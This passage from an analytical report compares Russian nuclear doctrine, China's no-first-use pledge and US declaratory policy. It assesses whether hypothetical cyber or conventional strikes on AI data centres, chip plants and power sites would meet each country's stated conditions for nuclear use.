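For attacks on AI infrastructure, condition (e) is the most important change of 2024. It doesn't specify a number of weapons, a minimum level of damage or a list of targets. Krivolapov says Russian leaders will decide according to circumstances what counts as "massive" and which targets might call for a nuclear response.

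Dmitri Trenin, another specialist in the collection by Krivolapov and colleagues, reads the condition broadly. He thinks a massive missile or drone attack would be ample grounds for a nuclear strike, whatever the weapons' capabilities. Schneider also reads it broadly. He observes that modern conventional wars involve massive launches of aircraft and missiles, and that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began with one. He suspects that Russia wants to be free to bomb other countries' infrastructure without suffering the same in return.

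PISM reads the massive-launch condition more narrowly, in the context of a major attack on Russia's nuclear arsenal and leadership, which has for years been the concern of Russian thinking about ballistic missile warnings. In its view, a limited number of short-range missiles would not qualify, and it rejects a suggestion by Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, that American missiles fired by Ukraine could.

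The wording favours the broad reading, because it lists tactical aircraft and drones, which are not the obvious weapons for destroying Russia's nuclear arsenal. Vadim Kozyulin, also in the collection by Krivolapov and colleagues, says that recent events could have served as a pretext under the new condition. But Russia has not answered Ukraine's strikes on its territory with nuclear weapons, which suggests its actual threshold is closer to the narrow reading.

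Condition (e) also requires the weapons to cross Russia's border, so its wording would not cover any number of drones that an attacker smuggled into the country and released near their targets.

### A lower threshold or a louder warning

Almost all analysts agree that the new wording is broader. Kimball (2024), in *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, writes that it "appears to lower the threshold for nuclear use", and several of the Russian specialists agree. Analysts disagree about whether Russia has become more willing to use nuclear weapons.

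Schneider thinks the public doctrine understates a real danger. The Russian state news agency TASS reported that the 2024 doctrine has a confidential part that details situations in which Russia could use nuclear weapons. Yuriy Baluyevskiy, a former chief of Russia's General Staff, said in 2014 that classified documents contained conditions for pre-emptive nuclear strikes. The *Financial Times* described leaked Russian military files from 2008 to 2014 that allowed nuclear use after an enemy landing on Russian territory or the defeat of units guarding the border.

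This evidence suggests that Russia's guidance on using nuclear weapons has long been looser than its public statements. It is weaker evidence that the guidance changed in 2024. If the secret plans already allowed early nuclear use, Russia may only have brought its declared policy closer to them. The leaked files are also more than ten years old, and Russia did not launch a nuclear strike when Ukrainian troops captured part of its Kursk region.

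According to PISM, the revision was meant to frighten Western governments into giving Ukraine less help, and it did not make nuclear use in the war more likely. The timing supports this, since Russia published the doctrine less than two days after news reports that the United States would let Ukraine fire American ATACMS ballistic missiles into the Kursk region. But those reports cannot explain the doctrine's contents. Putin had announced the main changes eight weeks earlier, and Liang and Mutalov report his claim that specialists from several ministries had worked on them for a year. PISM also attributes the changes to Russia's greater reliance on nuclear forces after the war weakened its conventional ones.

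Some of the Russian specialists present the revision as stabilising. Topychkanov praises Russia for preparing and publishing it openly. Krivolapov argues that a detailed list reassures adversaries that Russia will not use nuclear weapons in other circumstances. Dmitry Stefanovich doubts that lowering the threshold is good in itself, but thinks the document may prove stabilising at a time of acute confrontation. Kozyulin welcomes clearer red lines but warns that no free rungs remain on the "escalation ladder", the series of steps by which a conflict grows.

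It is hard to accept that the doctrine's clarity makes it reassuring, because Krivolapov himself leaves Russian leaders to decide what "massive" means. The Polish reading fits Russia's behaviour better. Even so, a signal can have lasting effects. In November 2022 Russia officially said that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation", and Podvig argues that the narrow wording helped others show that Russia's threats were empty. The broader wording would make that harder.

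### What Russian officials have said since

Russian officials have described the test differently. In June 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, warned that an encroachment on Russia or its territorial integrity could, at worst, bring a nuclear response, even against a country without nuclear weapons (Vesti.bg, *Сергей Рябков отправи нови ядрени предупреждения към западните държави*, 2026). In July Peskov told a Swiss magazine that Russia would use nuclear weapons if something threatened the very existence of the state, and otherwise would not (Keskin, *Песков*, 2026). Russia dropped that test from its deterrence policy in 2024. By October he was saying that the conditions concerned territorial integrity above all (Govorit Moskva, *Песков*, 2026).

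Medvedev's article is the fullest commentary. In the extracts in Kommersant, he claims that Ukraine and its Western supporters have already "formally" created situations in which Russia allows a nuclear strike. He says Russia did not launch one because the president considers every factor, including whether the response would be proportionate to the actual harm, and because the war had not yet made nuclear use directly necessary. He also says the doctrine largely serves to signal the consequences of crossing Russia's red lines, which is close to the Polish view.

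Medvedev then writes that the president is obliged to use nuclear weapons when the listed scenarios arise, but the doctrine contains no such obligation. His claim also contradicts what he has just said, because if some of the scenarios have already arisen, Putin has been ignoring the obligation.

Medvedev again goes beyond the text on preventive strikes. He concedes that the doctrine does not directly provide for them, but argues that it in effect permits them when Russia's existence is at stake or an enemy has caused it "unacceptable damage". He bases this partly on combining the massive launch in paragraph 19 with the risk of man-made disasters in paragraph 15, which the doctrine treats separately. Vedomosti notes that the claim about preventive strikes appears in a footnote, and that the nuclear warnings are in a longer version on Medvedev's website.

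None of this binds Putin, who alone would make the decision. Four days before the article appeared, Putin had joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, as Vesti.bg's *Медведев заплаши с „превантивен ядрен удар* (2026) reported. Medvedev's commentary is useful for its point about proportionality. Even an official known for nuclear threats accepts that an attack can meet a condition for using nuclear weapons without being a good enough reason to use them.

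### Test strikes 1 to 3

The table shows which conditions each test strike could meet on a literal reading, if the sites had no role in Russia's nuclear forces.

| | 2020 doctrine | 2024 doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Test strike 1: covert cyber sabotage of one AI site | None | None |
| Test strike 2 with a cruise missile or a few drones | None | None |
| Test strike 2 with ballistic missiles | (a) | (a) |
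| Test strike 3 with aircraft, cruise missiles and drones | (d), only if the state's existence is in jeopardy | (e), and possibly (d) |

Test strike 1 is the easiest to judge. It involves no launch across the border and no conventional weapon, and the damaged site does not help Russia launch its missiles. Putin might well call the sabotage a violation of sovereignty, as he did with cyber espionage, but the doctrine does not provide for a nuclear strike on that basis.

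In test strike 2 the choice of weapon matters more than the damage. The loss of one remote data centre would not critically threaten the Russian state, and a single cruise missile is not a massive launch. Condition (a), however, sets no minimum size for an attack with ballistic missiles, so firing two of them at an isolated building would meet its wording. Destroying the same building with a cruise missile would not. On the Polish reading, Russia would not regard so small an attack as the kind condition (a) is about, but its leaders would have only minutes to judge the attack's size.

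The 2024 revision makes the most difference to test strike 3. Attacking 45 sites with two missiles each would take 90 missiles, and more if Russia shot some down. Most people would call that massive, so condition (e) would be met once the missiles crossed the border, even if all of them were heading for data centres or chip plants. Under the 2020 doctrine, the same attack would have met none of the conditions unless it endangered the existence of the state. An attacker could avoid a massive launch by spreading the strikes over several weeks, but that would give Russia time to move chips and strengthen its air defences.

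Whether test strike 3 also meets condition (d) depends on how much Russia relies on its AI computing. Losing its small stock of AI chips would set back Russian companies and researchers, but it would be hard to describe the loss as a critical threat to the state unless the army or essential public services depended on those chips. If that dependence grows, the same strike could come to meet the condition even if the doctrine doesn't change. The reference to territorial integrity adds little to the case, since missiles violate a country's territory without taking any of it away.

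Attacking the power sites would be riskier. If a long winter blackout stopped the government from functioning, Russian leaders might see a critical threat to sovereignty even if they cared little about the AI chips.

Medvedev's point about proportionality offers less protection in this case than in the others. A president can compare a response with the harm done only after the harm has happened, but condition (e) is met when the missiles cross the border. At that point, he might not know whether they are aimed at data centres or at his nuclear forces.

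## China: the no-first-use pledge and its reported exceptions

China says it would use nuclear weapons only if an enemy had used them first, whereas Russia lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, contains the current wording of the pledge, which commits China to no first use of nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in about 20 years.

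Read literally, the pledge rules out a nuclear response to any non-nuclear attack on AI infrastructure, whether the attacker uses malicious code or conventional cruise missiles, and whether one site is lost or 45.

It is less clear whether China would keep its no-first-use pledge in a war. Foreign analysts have found possible exceptions in debates among Chinese strategists and in a manual for missile officers. The Pentagon has separately assessed what Chinese leaders would do if they were losing. China is also learning to launch its missiles before an enemy's warheads land.

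### What China has promised

China pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons when it tested its first one in 1964. Its leaders had decided to build the bomb in 1955 because of nuclear threats they felt they had faced during the Korean War and the crises over Taiwan, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026). They wanted nuclear weapons to resist blackmail by the superpowers, not to fight a war. Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, said in 1957 that the force "should not be large". A few missiles that could survive an attack and then hit some cities were enough to resist blackmail, and firing them first would have been suicidal.

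China has since tried to persuade the other recognised nuclear powers to make the same promise. In January 1994 it sent the United States, Russia, Britain and France a draft treaty on mutual no first use. Russia and China exchanged no-first-use promises that year. In 1998 the United States agreed only that it and China would not aim their nuclear weapons at each other. China proposed the treaty again in July 2024.

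China's 2013 defence white paper did not mention the pledge, and some American analysts wondered whether the policy had changed. *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a study for a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, recounts the reply from Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general. She said that the paper had a new format and still described the missile force's job as deterring nuclear attack and carrying out nuclear counterattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* quotes the pledge from the 2019 defence paper and finds that the nuclear passages mostly repeat those of 2015. China repeated the pledge in 2026 in a submission to the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Zee News' *7 ठिकानों पर सीक्रेट कंस्ट्रक्शन, चीन में न्यूक्लियर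 साइट्स का सॉलिड एक्शन* (2026) reported. Cheng thinks any future omission would probably be deliberate, because Beijing now knows how closely foreigners look for the words.

In the same sentence as its no-first-use pledge, China "unconditionally undertakes not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons" against countries that have none. That promise would rule out a nuclear strike on Japan even if Japan bombed a Chinese data centre with American help. Russia, by contrast, treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's help as a joint attack and keeps an exception for it.

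Only the second promise mentions threats. China has told the United States that it will not use nuclear weapons first, but this wording does not rule out threatening to. The State Council Information Office claims that China has never used nuclear weapons to threaten other countries and does not intend them for that purpose. A nuclear threat against the United States would contradict this description of Chinese policy without breaking the no-first-use pledge.

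The white paper also discusses AI, as a field that needs international rules and as a technology that is upsetting the military balance, but its passages on nuclear policy do not mention AI. In a general paragraph on defence policy, which does not mention nuclear weapons, China promises to safeguard its "sovereignty, security, and development interests". An attack on its data centres would plainly harm those interests, but China has conventional forces to defend them.

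### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

The best-supported ambiguity is whether the pledge would hold after a conventional attack on China's own nuclear missiles. If the United States destroyed some Chinese launchers with accurate conventional weapons, China could not fire its remaining nuclear missiles under a plain reading of the pledge, because no nuclear weapon had been used against it. It might then lose those missiles in the next attack.

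Cunningham and Fravel (2015) found Chinese strategists debating whether "first use" should be defined so narrowly. They argue that China allows "limited ambiguity" about how the pledge applies to conventional attacks on its nuclear forces and infrastructure, mainly to deter the United States from trying one. This is two scholars' interpretation of an expert debate, and no Chinese government document states the exception. Officially, the pledge applies under "any circumstances", including after such an attack. The official position does not refute their argument, since a government that wanted the ambiguity would have good reason not to put it in writing.

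La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, which reports that some of China's military researchers doubt its arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI. These fears are about the future, and the investigation does not show that AI can already find China's mobile or hidden missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute a very similar fear to Chinese leaders in their argument for sabotage. American AI could therefore put more strain on China's no-first-use pledge than the loss of Chinese AI would.

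An attack on AI infrastructure would raise this doubt only if some of the targets served nuclear forces or were located next to them, as in test strike 4.

### The 2004 manual for missile officers

*The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a classified manual from 2004, contains the closest Chinese wording to an infrastructure trigger. China's missile force was called the Second Artillery until 2016, when it became the Rocket Force. Kulacki (2014), a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, translated the relevant section, which fills three of the manual's 405 pages.

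The section deals with a war that China is losing. An enemy with nuclear missiles and far better conventional weapons is making "intense and continuous attacks against our major strategic targets", and China has no good way to stop them. If the Supreme Command orders it, the missile force must then lower the threshold for nuclear coercion, which means threatening nuclear use to make the attacks stop. The manual gives four occasions for doing so:

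1. The enemy threatens nuclear power plants with conventional attack.
2. The enemy threatens other major targets on which many people's lives depend, such as large hydroelectric plants.
3. The enemy threatens medium or heavy conventional attacks on the capital, other large and medium-sized cities, or political and economic centres.
4. A conventional war keeps escalating until the survival of the nation is seriously threatened.

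The list dates from 2004 and does not mention data centres. But its examples are open-ended, and they already include some of the power stations that supply data centres. Chinese officers could reasonably call a large cluster of data centres and chip plants an economic centre. It would be much harder to describe a single remote building that way.

All four occasions call for threats. The force would first issue warnings on television and the internet, then display its weapons, and then carry out launch exercises. At the highest level, China would announce which targets it intended to hit.

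There is some evidence that China still prepares for this kind of signalling. In September 2024 it fired an unarmed intercontinental missile about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test since 1980. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), an annual report to Congress, interprets the launch as probably a rehearsal for a wartime deterrence operation. China's first nuclear response to an attack on its power stations might therefore be to fire a missile into an empty part of the ocean.

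The manual's guidance on what the force should do if the threat fails is hard to interpret. Officers must make sure that the situation "after switching to nuclear attack" would favour China, and show that "we do as we say". An American reader could easily take this as a plan for first use.

Kulacki reads the whole section as instructions for a bluff. Two pages later, the manual restates the pledge and includes an instruction to launch "only after the enemy has carried out a nuclear attack against our country". The lines about switching to nuclear attack also come under a heading about leaving room to manoeuvre, which suggests to him that China wants a way out of the threat. He also notes that China had a small arsenal, kept off alert, and would have faced catastrophic retaliation if it fired first. The bluff might still work, because many Americans doubt the pledge and nobody could be sure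 that Chinese leaders would keep control of their weapons in a crisis.

The argument that a Chinese threat of first use would be a bluff is fairly convincing, but weaker than in 2014. China now has more warheads and keeps part of its force at higher readiness, so first use would look less hopeless. China's repeated pledge is stronger evidence for a bluff because its secret manual, unlike the Soviet military's secret plans, contained the same rule that diplomats were announcing abroad.

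The manual is limited evidence, partly because it is 22 years old. A committee of military educators wrote it, under the supervision of the army's high command, to train people who operate missiles. It cannot change national policy, and it forbids missile units to lower the threshold on their own initiative. Cheng cautions that military texts do not necessarily reflect what Chinese leaders think. The manual is good evidence that the missile force once trained to make nuclear threats over attacks on cities and power plants, but not that China would carry out those threats. It also cannot show whether the Rocket Force still teaches the section.

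Even the threats could be dangerous. The manual itself implies that an enemy who sees China preparing to launch might strike first, so a nuclear war could begin even if China intended to keep its pledge throughout. Because of this risk, Kulacki reports, many Chinese experts believe the leadership would never choose the option.

Cheng reports that some Chinese analysts want to go further than the manual, arguing that attacks on critical infrastructure, or ones that pose an "enormous threat", should justify first use. Their call for a change suggests that they do not think current policy allows first use in these cases. The 2025 white paper addresses nuclear power plants, the first item in the manual's list, only through a general statement that China opposes any attack on peaceful nuclear facilities.

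### Taiwan and the survival of the regime

The Pentagon has also claimed a suspected exception that doesn't depend on the kind of target: China might use nuclear weapons first if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. It makes a milder claim in the passage on nuclear deterrence in its December 2025 report, which says that Beijing "probably increasingly seeks" to use its nuclear forces to discourage other countries from joining a conventional war, while continuing to reaffirm the pledge.

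These two claims need different evidence. A government can hope that its nuclear weapons will deter an intervention without having decided to use them if one happens. The existence of 600 warheads could be enough to deter the United States, whatever China said about them. The Pentagon does not disclose the intelligence behind its judgement, so outsiders cannot tell whether that judgement rests on Chinese plans or on guesses about how Chinese leaders would behave under pressure.

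Cheng reaches a similar view from published sources. She thinks that China still follows the pledge in its doctrine and operations, but that its leaders would probably consider abandoning it if they faced an existential threat. Her evidence includes the 2004 manual. She also cites Song Minghang, a master's student in Shanghai, who argues that no such pledge can be fully credible because any country would do whatever it needed to survive. Song may well be right, but his argument applies to every nuclear-armed state and reveals little about China in particular.

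Chinese writers give practical reasons for keeping the promise even over Taiwan:

- The United States has far more nuclear weapons, so a Chinese threat of first use might not keep it out of the war.
- Russia abandoned its own no-first-use pledge in 1993, and NATO expanded anyway.
- Abandoning the pledge could draw China into the kind of costly arms race that the Soviet Union entered, according to Pan Zhenqiang, another retired major general.

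Pan describes the pledge's opponents as a minority, though a popular one that includes some members of the armed forces. They complain that it would put China in "a very passive position" in a war over Taiwan. A general named Zhu said that China could change the policy and that it had applied only to countries without nuclear weapons. The US State Department called his remarks "highly irresponsible". NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, notes that Zhu later claimed to have been quoted out of context and that many analysts dismissed his comments as bravado. If his reading were official, the pledge would not cover the United States. But the white paper makes a separate promise to non-nuclear states, which would be redundant if the no-first-use pledge covered only them.

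Under the survival argument, whether China used nuclear weapons after an attack on its AI infrastructure would depend more on the surrounding war than on the attack itself. In peacetime, losing its largest data centres would be expensive and humiliating, but the party would still govern. If the same attack came while China was losing its fleet in the Taiwan Strait, Chinese leaders might see it as part of an attempt to bring them down.

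The argument could also apply in peacetime if Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to build superintelligence and had just destroyed China's only means of catching up. They might then see the attack as the start of permanent subjection. This is the most worrying case for an attacker who relies on the pledge, and it is also when advocates of sabotage expect an attack to be most tempting. No Chinese source cited here connects the pledge with such a scenario.

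### Launching on early warning

China traditionally planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. The Pentagon believes China is now working towards what it calls an early-warning counterstrike, in which it would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first enemy warhead exploded.

In the Department of Defense's account, satellites with infrared sensors can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars then detect the missile while it is still thousands of kilometres away, giving commanders a second source of information. If the leadership orders a counterstrike, missiles in silos can be launched quickly. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike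 would require.

Official Chinese statements confirm only part of this. In the white paper, China says it is improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. But the two accounts are compatible, and Cheng also thinks China is probably adopting the new posture.

Whether a launch on warning would break the pledge depends on when an enemy has "used" a nuclear weapon. If American nuclear missiles were already on their way, most people would regard a Chinese launch as retaliation. But the 2004 manual says the enemy must have "carried out" an attack, which might mean waiting for the explosion. Cunningham and Fravel found that Chinese strategists disagreed about whether launch on warning was consistent with no first use.

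If China launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, or because it mistook conventional missiles for nuclear ones, it would be the first to use them, even though its leaders believed they were keeping their promise. Unlike Russia's condition on missile warning, China's pledge allows a nuclear response only if the enemy's weapons are nuclear, but Chinese leaders might have to guess whether incoming missiles were.

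Much depends on choices that China has not made public, including, according to Cheng, whether two different kinds of sensor must agree, who may give the order, and whether the leadership can decide to wait. She cites Hans Kristensen, a specialist on nuclear forces, who thinks there might be only a couple of minutes to deliberate. Cheng doubts that Xi Jinping would let officers launch without him, given his purges of the Rocket Force's commanders. The white paper also describes nuclear command as highly centralised under the Central Military Commission, the party body that controls the armed forces. Central control reduces the risk of an unauthorised launch without improving the accuracy of the warning.

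### Does the pledge bind China?

No court or treaty enforces the pledge, and Xi could abandon it immediately by giving an order. Charles Richard, who commanded American nuclear forces in 2021, said he could drive a truck through it. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, calls China's no-first-use diplomacy a diversion. The Pentagon complains that China cites its pledge as a reason to refuse serious talks on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. That is a fair criticism of Chinese diplomacy, but it does not show that the pledge is false, because China could mean it and still use it as an excuse to avoid talks.

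Defenders of the pledge can point to how China has managed its weapons. For decades it stored warheads apart from missiles, which would make little sense for a country that planned to strike first. Its launch exercises assume that an enemy has already attacked with nuclear weapons, and crews practise in conditions of radioactive contamination. China has also made the pledge part of its reputation as a responsible nuclear power, so abandoning it would hurt China diplomatically.

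The next decade will be a better test of China's no-first-use pledge than its record so far. Its decades of restraint are consistent with a sincere pledge, but also with a lack of good alternatives, because for most of its nuclear history China was too weak to strike first effectively. Zhang notes that even in 2019 most of its warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Talmadge and colleagues found that a pledge matters least when a state lacks an effective first-strike option.

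Cheng looks for five signs that China might be moving away from the pledge and finds two: China has attached more warheads to missiles, and some units practise going on high alert. Both could equally come from a wish to retaliate faster. She finds no first-use exercises, no recent official statements that omit the pledge and no growing support among Chinese writers for abandoning it. The absence of first-use exercises is useful evidence, though a country could hold them in secret or use its retaliation drills to practise striking first.

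### What more warheads and loaded silos show

China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built about 320 silos for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles in three desert fields since 2020. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of them now contain missiles.

Some American officials see this as preparation for first use. In 2021 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, said the new missiles would give China a "de facto first-strike capability". Kristensen replied that the same could be said of any nuclear-armed state. His point is hard to dispute, since a missile that can be used to retaliate can also be used to strike first.

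Zhang offers a different explanation. In the 1980s China built a force large enough to hit Soviet cities and then stopped building. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary. They worried that American strikes could destroy most of their missiles and that missile defences could stop the rest. On this account, China now needs a much larger force to meet its old standard of being able to strike back reliably. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* likewise argues that the buildup strengthens deterrence without contradicting the pledge. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, reads the white paper as tacitly acknowledging that China is expanding its arsenal to protect its ability to strike back.

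Others are less sure that China's aims are still so limited. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that the expansion and China's interest in launching under attack raise urgent questions about whether China still seeks only nuclear stability with the United States. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, stresses an American commander's remark that China had outpaced every previous estimate. The Pentagon assessment itself, however, found that warhead production had slowed in 2024.

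The number of warheads is weak evidence of whether China would use nuclear weapons first. Even 1,000 would not let China disarm the United States, which has about 3,700 in its military stockpile, many on submarines. A country that wanted to use one nuclear weapon first, as a warning, would not need 1,000. Smaller, more precise weapons would be more relevant to that kind of use. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb, but it describes their purpose as limited counterstrikes.

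A missile in a silo may not have a nuclear warhead on it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China has deployed about 34 warheads and keeps the rest in storage, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). The Pentagon believes the new silos hold far more missiles than that, so either many of those missiles have no warheads or the institute's estimate is too low. If China begins to keep warheads on most of them, it will be able to retaliate within minutes, but other countries will lose one of their best reasons to think it could not strike without preparation.

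The buildup weakens one practical argument for the pledge. Song, the master's student, analysed a hypothetical Chinese first strike and concluded that China should keep its promise because American defences would stop all but a few missiles. Several hundred more missiles would change that calculation. American retaliation would still be devastating, which is probably the more important reason for restraint.

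### Test strikes 1 to 3

The table below compares the pledge with the 2004 manual, assuming that none of the targets has a role in China's nuclear forces.

| | Nuclear use under the pledge | Nuclear threats under the 2004 manual |
|---|---|---|
| Test strike 1: covert cyber sabotage of one AI site | Excluded | No occasion fits |
| Test strike 2: conventional strike on one remote data centre | Excluded | Probably no occasion fits |
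| Test strike 3: conventional strikes on several dozen sites | Excluded | Several occasions could fit |

Test strike 1 falls well outside any reported exception. The manual covers conventional bombardment in a major war, and sabotage of a training site would not threaten the regime. China could respond in many ways without nuclear weapons, including with sabotage.

The same is broadly true of test strike 2. An attack on one remote building is neither intense nor continuous, and few people would die. However, a ballistic missile flying towards China might set off its early-warning system, and the leadership would have to decide within minutes what was coming. A cruise missile would be less likely to look like the start of a nuclear attack.

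Test strike 3 also falls outside the pledge, but it resembles the situation the manual describes. Strikes on thirty large data centres could destroy most of China's computing capacity, but the ten power sites matter more under the manual. The attack would fit the manual's first occasion if one of those sites were a nuclear power plant, and the second if one were a large dam. Strikes on chip plants in or near big cities could fit the third.

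An attacker could avoid some of this by not striking dams, nuclear plants or anything in a city. But in the simulated attacks on computing capacity, the longest delays came from bombing new capacity month after month. Such a campaign would be intense and continuous, and China might well have no good way to stop it with conventional weapons.

China's leaders might then threaten nuclear use while still intending to keep the pledge. They would almost certainly also retaliate with conventional weapons, which the white paper's principle of striking only after being attacked would permit. American data centres would be obvious targets. An attacker who relied on the no-first-use pledge would therefore also be relying on both governments to stop fighting before either feared for its survival.

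## The United States: extreme circumstances and vital interests

The United States says it would consider using nuclear weapons only "in extreme circumstances" to defend its "vital interests" or those of its allies and partners. It does not list specific conditions, as Russia does, or pledge no first use, as China does. How strict the policy is depends largely on what a president regards as extreme and vital. It does not require an enemy to have used a nuclear weapon, and as worded it does not even require an attack.

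In 2018 the Pentagon added that extreme circumstances could include attacks on civilian infrastructure. Neither Russia's five conditions nor China's pledge explicitly mentions civilian infrastructure, so the American wording comes closest to describing a large attack on data centres.

### One sentence in three reviews

Pentagon officials used essentially the same sentence in the Nuclear Posture Reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022, under Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Their account of which non-nuclear attacks might count as extreme circumstances has changed more.

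The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review described non-nuclear attacks by the type of weapon used. It said US nuclear weapons might still help to deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack in "a narrow range of contingencies", if the attacker had nuclear weapons or was breaking its non-proliferation obligations.

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, published by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, states that extreme circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". These "include, but are not limited to" attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. The review describes such attacks mainly by effect and target, and none of its examples depends on which non-nuclear weapon the attacker uses.

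Biden had favoured declaring that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter or answer nuclear attacks. His officials studied both a sole purpose declaration and a no first use policy, and adopted neither. *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats*, from the conservative outlet The Blaze, reasonably says that the result broke Biden's promise, but wrongly presents the policy as new. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, more accurately describes it as an incomplete rejection of the 2018 change.

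| | 2010 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear attacks that might count | A narrow range of conventional, chemical or biological attacks | "Significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" | A "narrow range" of "high consequence, strategic-level attacks" |
| Civilian infrastructure | No mention in the passage on nuclear use | An example of what might count | No mention in the passage on nuclear use |
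| Sole purpose declaration | A goal for later | Rejected | A goal for later |

The word "narrow" in the 2022 text suggests fewer cases than the open list of 2018. But the 2022 text describes the attacks by their consequences, so it could still cover a sufficiently destructive attack on infrastructure, whatever the means used.

### Which wording is in force

The last formal review, in 2022, informed the 2024 employment guidance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Current officials prefer its predecessor. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 March 2026 that he did not plan a formal posture review and thought the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "was very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026).

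The Pentagon began a narrower "nuclear strategy review" instead. Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress two weeks later that it would examine whether the United States has enough weapons of the right kinds to deter Russia and China at once. On 5 August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed the results at a conference in Omaha. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that both men said declaratory policy would stay the same.

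The reports from Omaha do not make clear whether "unchanged" refers to the 2022 wording, which is the most recent formal statement, or to the 2018 wording that Colby praised. For most purposes the difference is small, since both reviews allow for nuclear first use after a non-nuclear strategic attack. But an attacker would be unwise to rely on the absence of "infrastructure" from the 2022 passage, because the official who runs nuclear policy admires the 2018 text, which includes the word.

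More details may never become public. Colby described the work as a fresh look at employment guidance and said the Pentagon would not release it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). The law requires the executive branch to give Congress a summary of changes to the guidance 60 days before they take effect. On 24 November, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley were still asking for a classified briefing and requested answers to written questions by 15 December, Defense Daily reported.

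### More limited options

Colby argues that existing plans are too destructive to be believable. He told the Omaha audience that strategic nuclear options could cause a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about", though he thought it more likely that political leaders would refuse to use them. He wants "rationally employable, limited options", which Liang takes to mean more tactical nuclear weapons, with shorter ranges and smaller yields.

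New employment guidance that offered more limited nuclear options could lower the actual American threshold for nuclear use after an attack on AI infrastructure, even if declared policy stayed the same. A president who had lost thirty data centres and could retaliate with nuclear weapons only by devastating another country would almost certainly look for a non-nuclear response. A single small warhead aimed at an isolated military base would be easier to consider, though it would still risk a much larger war.

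Correll argues that a greater variety of weapons would "raise the threshold" for an adversary to use nuclear weapons in a regional war. The American threshold, however, could fall. Liang notes that neither official gave much indication of whether the new weapons would be for starting a nuclear conflict or responding to one. The Arms Control Association (2026) worries that the United States will come to depend on threats to start a nuclear war as part of its regional defence strategy.

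However, the options Correll described include cyber and conventional ones, so they would also give a president alternatives to nuclear use. Colby said he was more afraid of a local conventional war in which someone used a nuclear weapon and the conflict then escalated. None of the reports from Omaha connects the new options with data centres.

Before he returned to government, Colby co-wrote a 2022 report that recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on China's defence industry as well as its troops. That industry could plausibly include chip plants that supply the Chinese army. The report was a private proposal and is not evidence of current American plans.

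### Extreme but not existential

In 2022 General Anthony Cotton, who was about to take over Strategic Command, disclosed that the team working on that year's review had considered replacing "extreme" with the stricter word "existential". The team decided that "calculated ambiguity" was more prudent, as The Washington Times (2022) reported.

The choice matters because an existential test would exclude almost any attack on AI infrastructure. In the earlier worked example, test strike 3 destroyed about a fifth of American AI compute, a severe loss that would not end the United States. Such an attack could still arguably count as an "extreme" circumstance. Colby's language in Omaha also suggests that the test is not existential, since he wanted a strategy suited to American interests that are, in specific cases, "non-existential".

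The few examples officials have given are mostly far graver than the loss of some data centres. In the 2018 review, they wrote that a terrorist nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would qualify as an extreme circumstance. A Pentagon official later said the same of a Russian nuclear strike on a NATO country.

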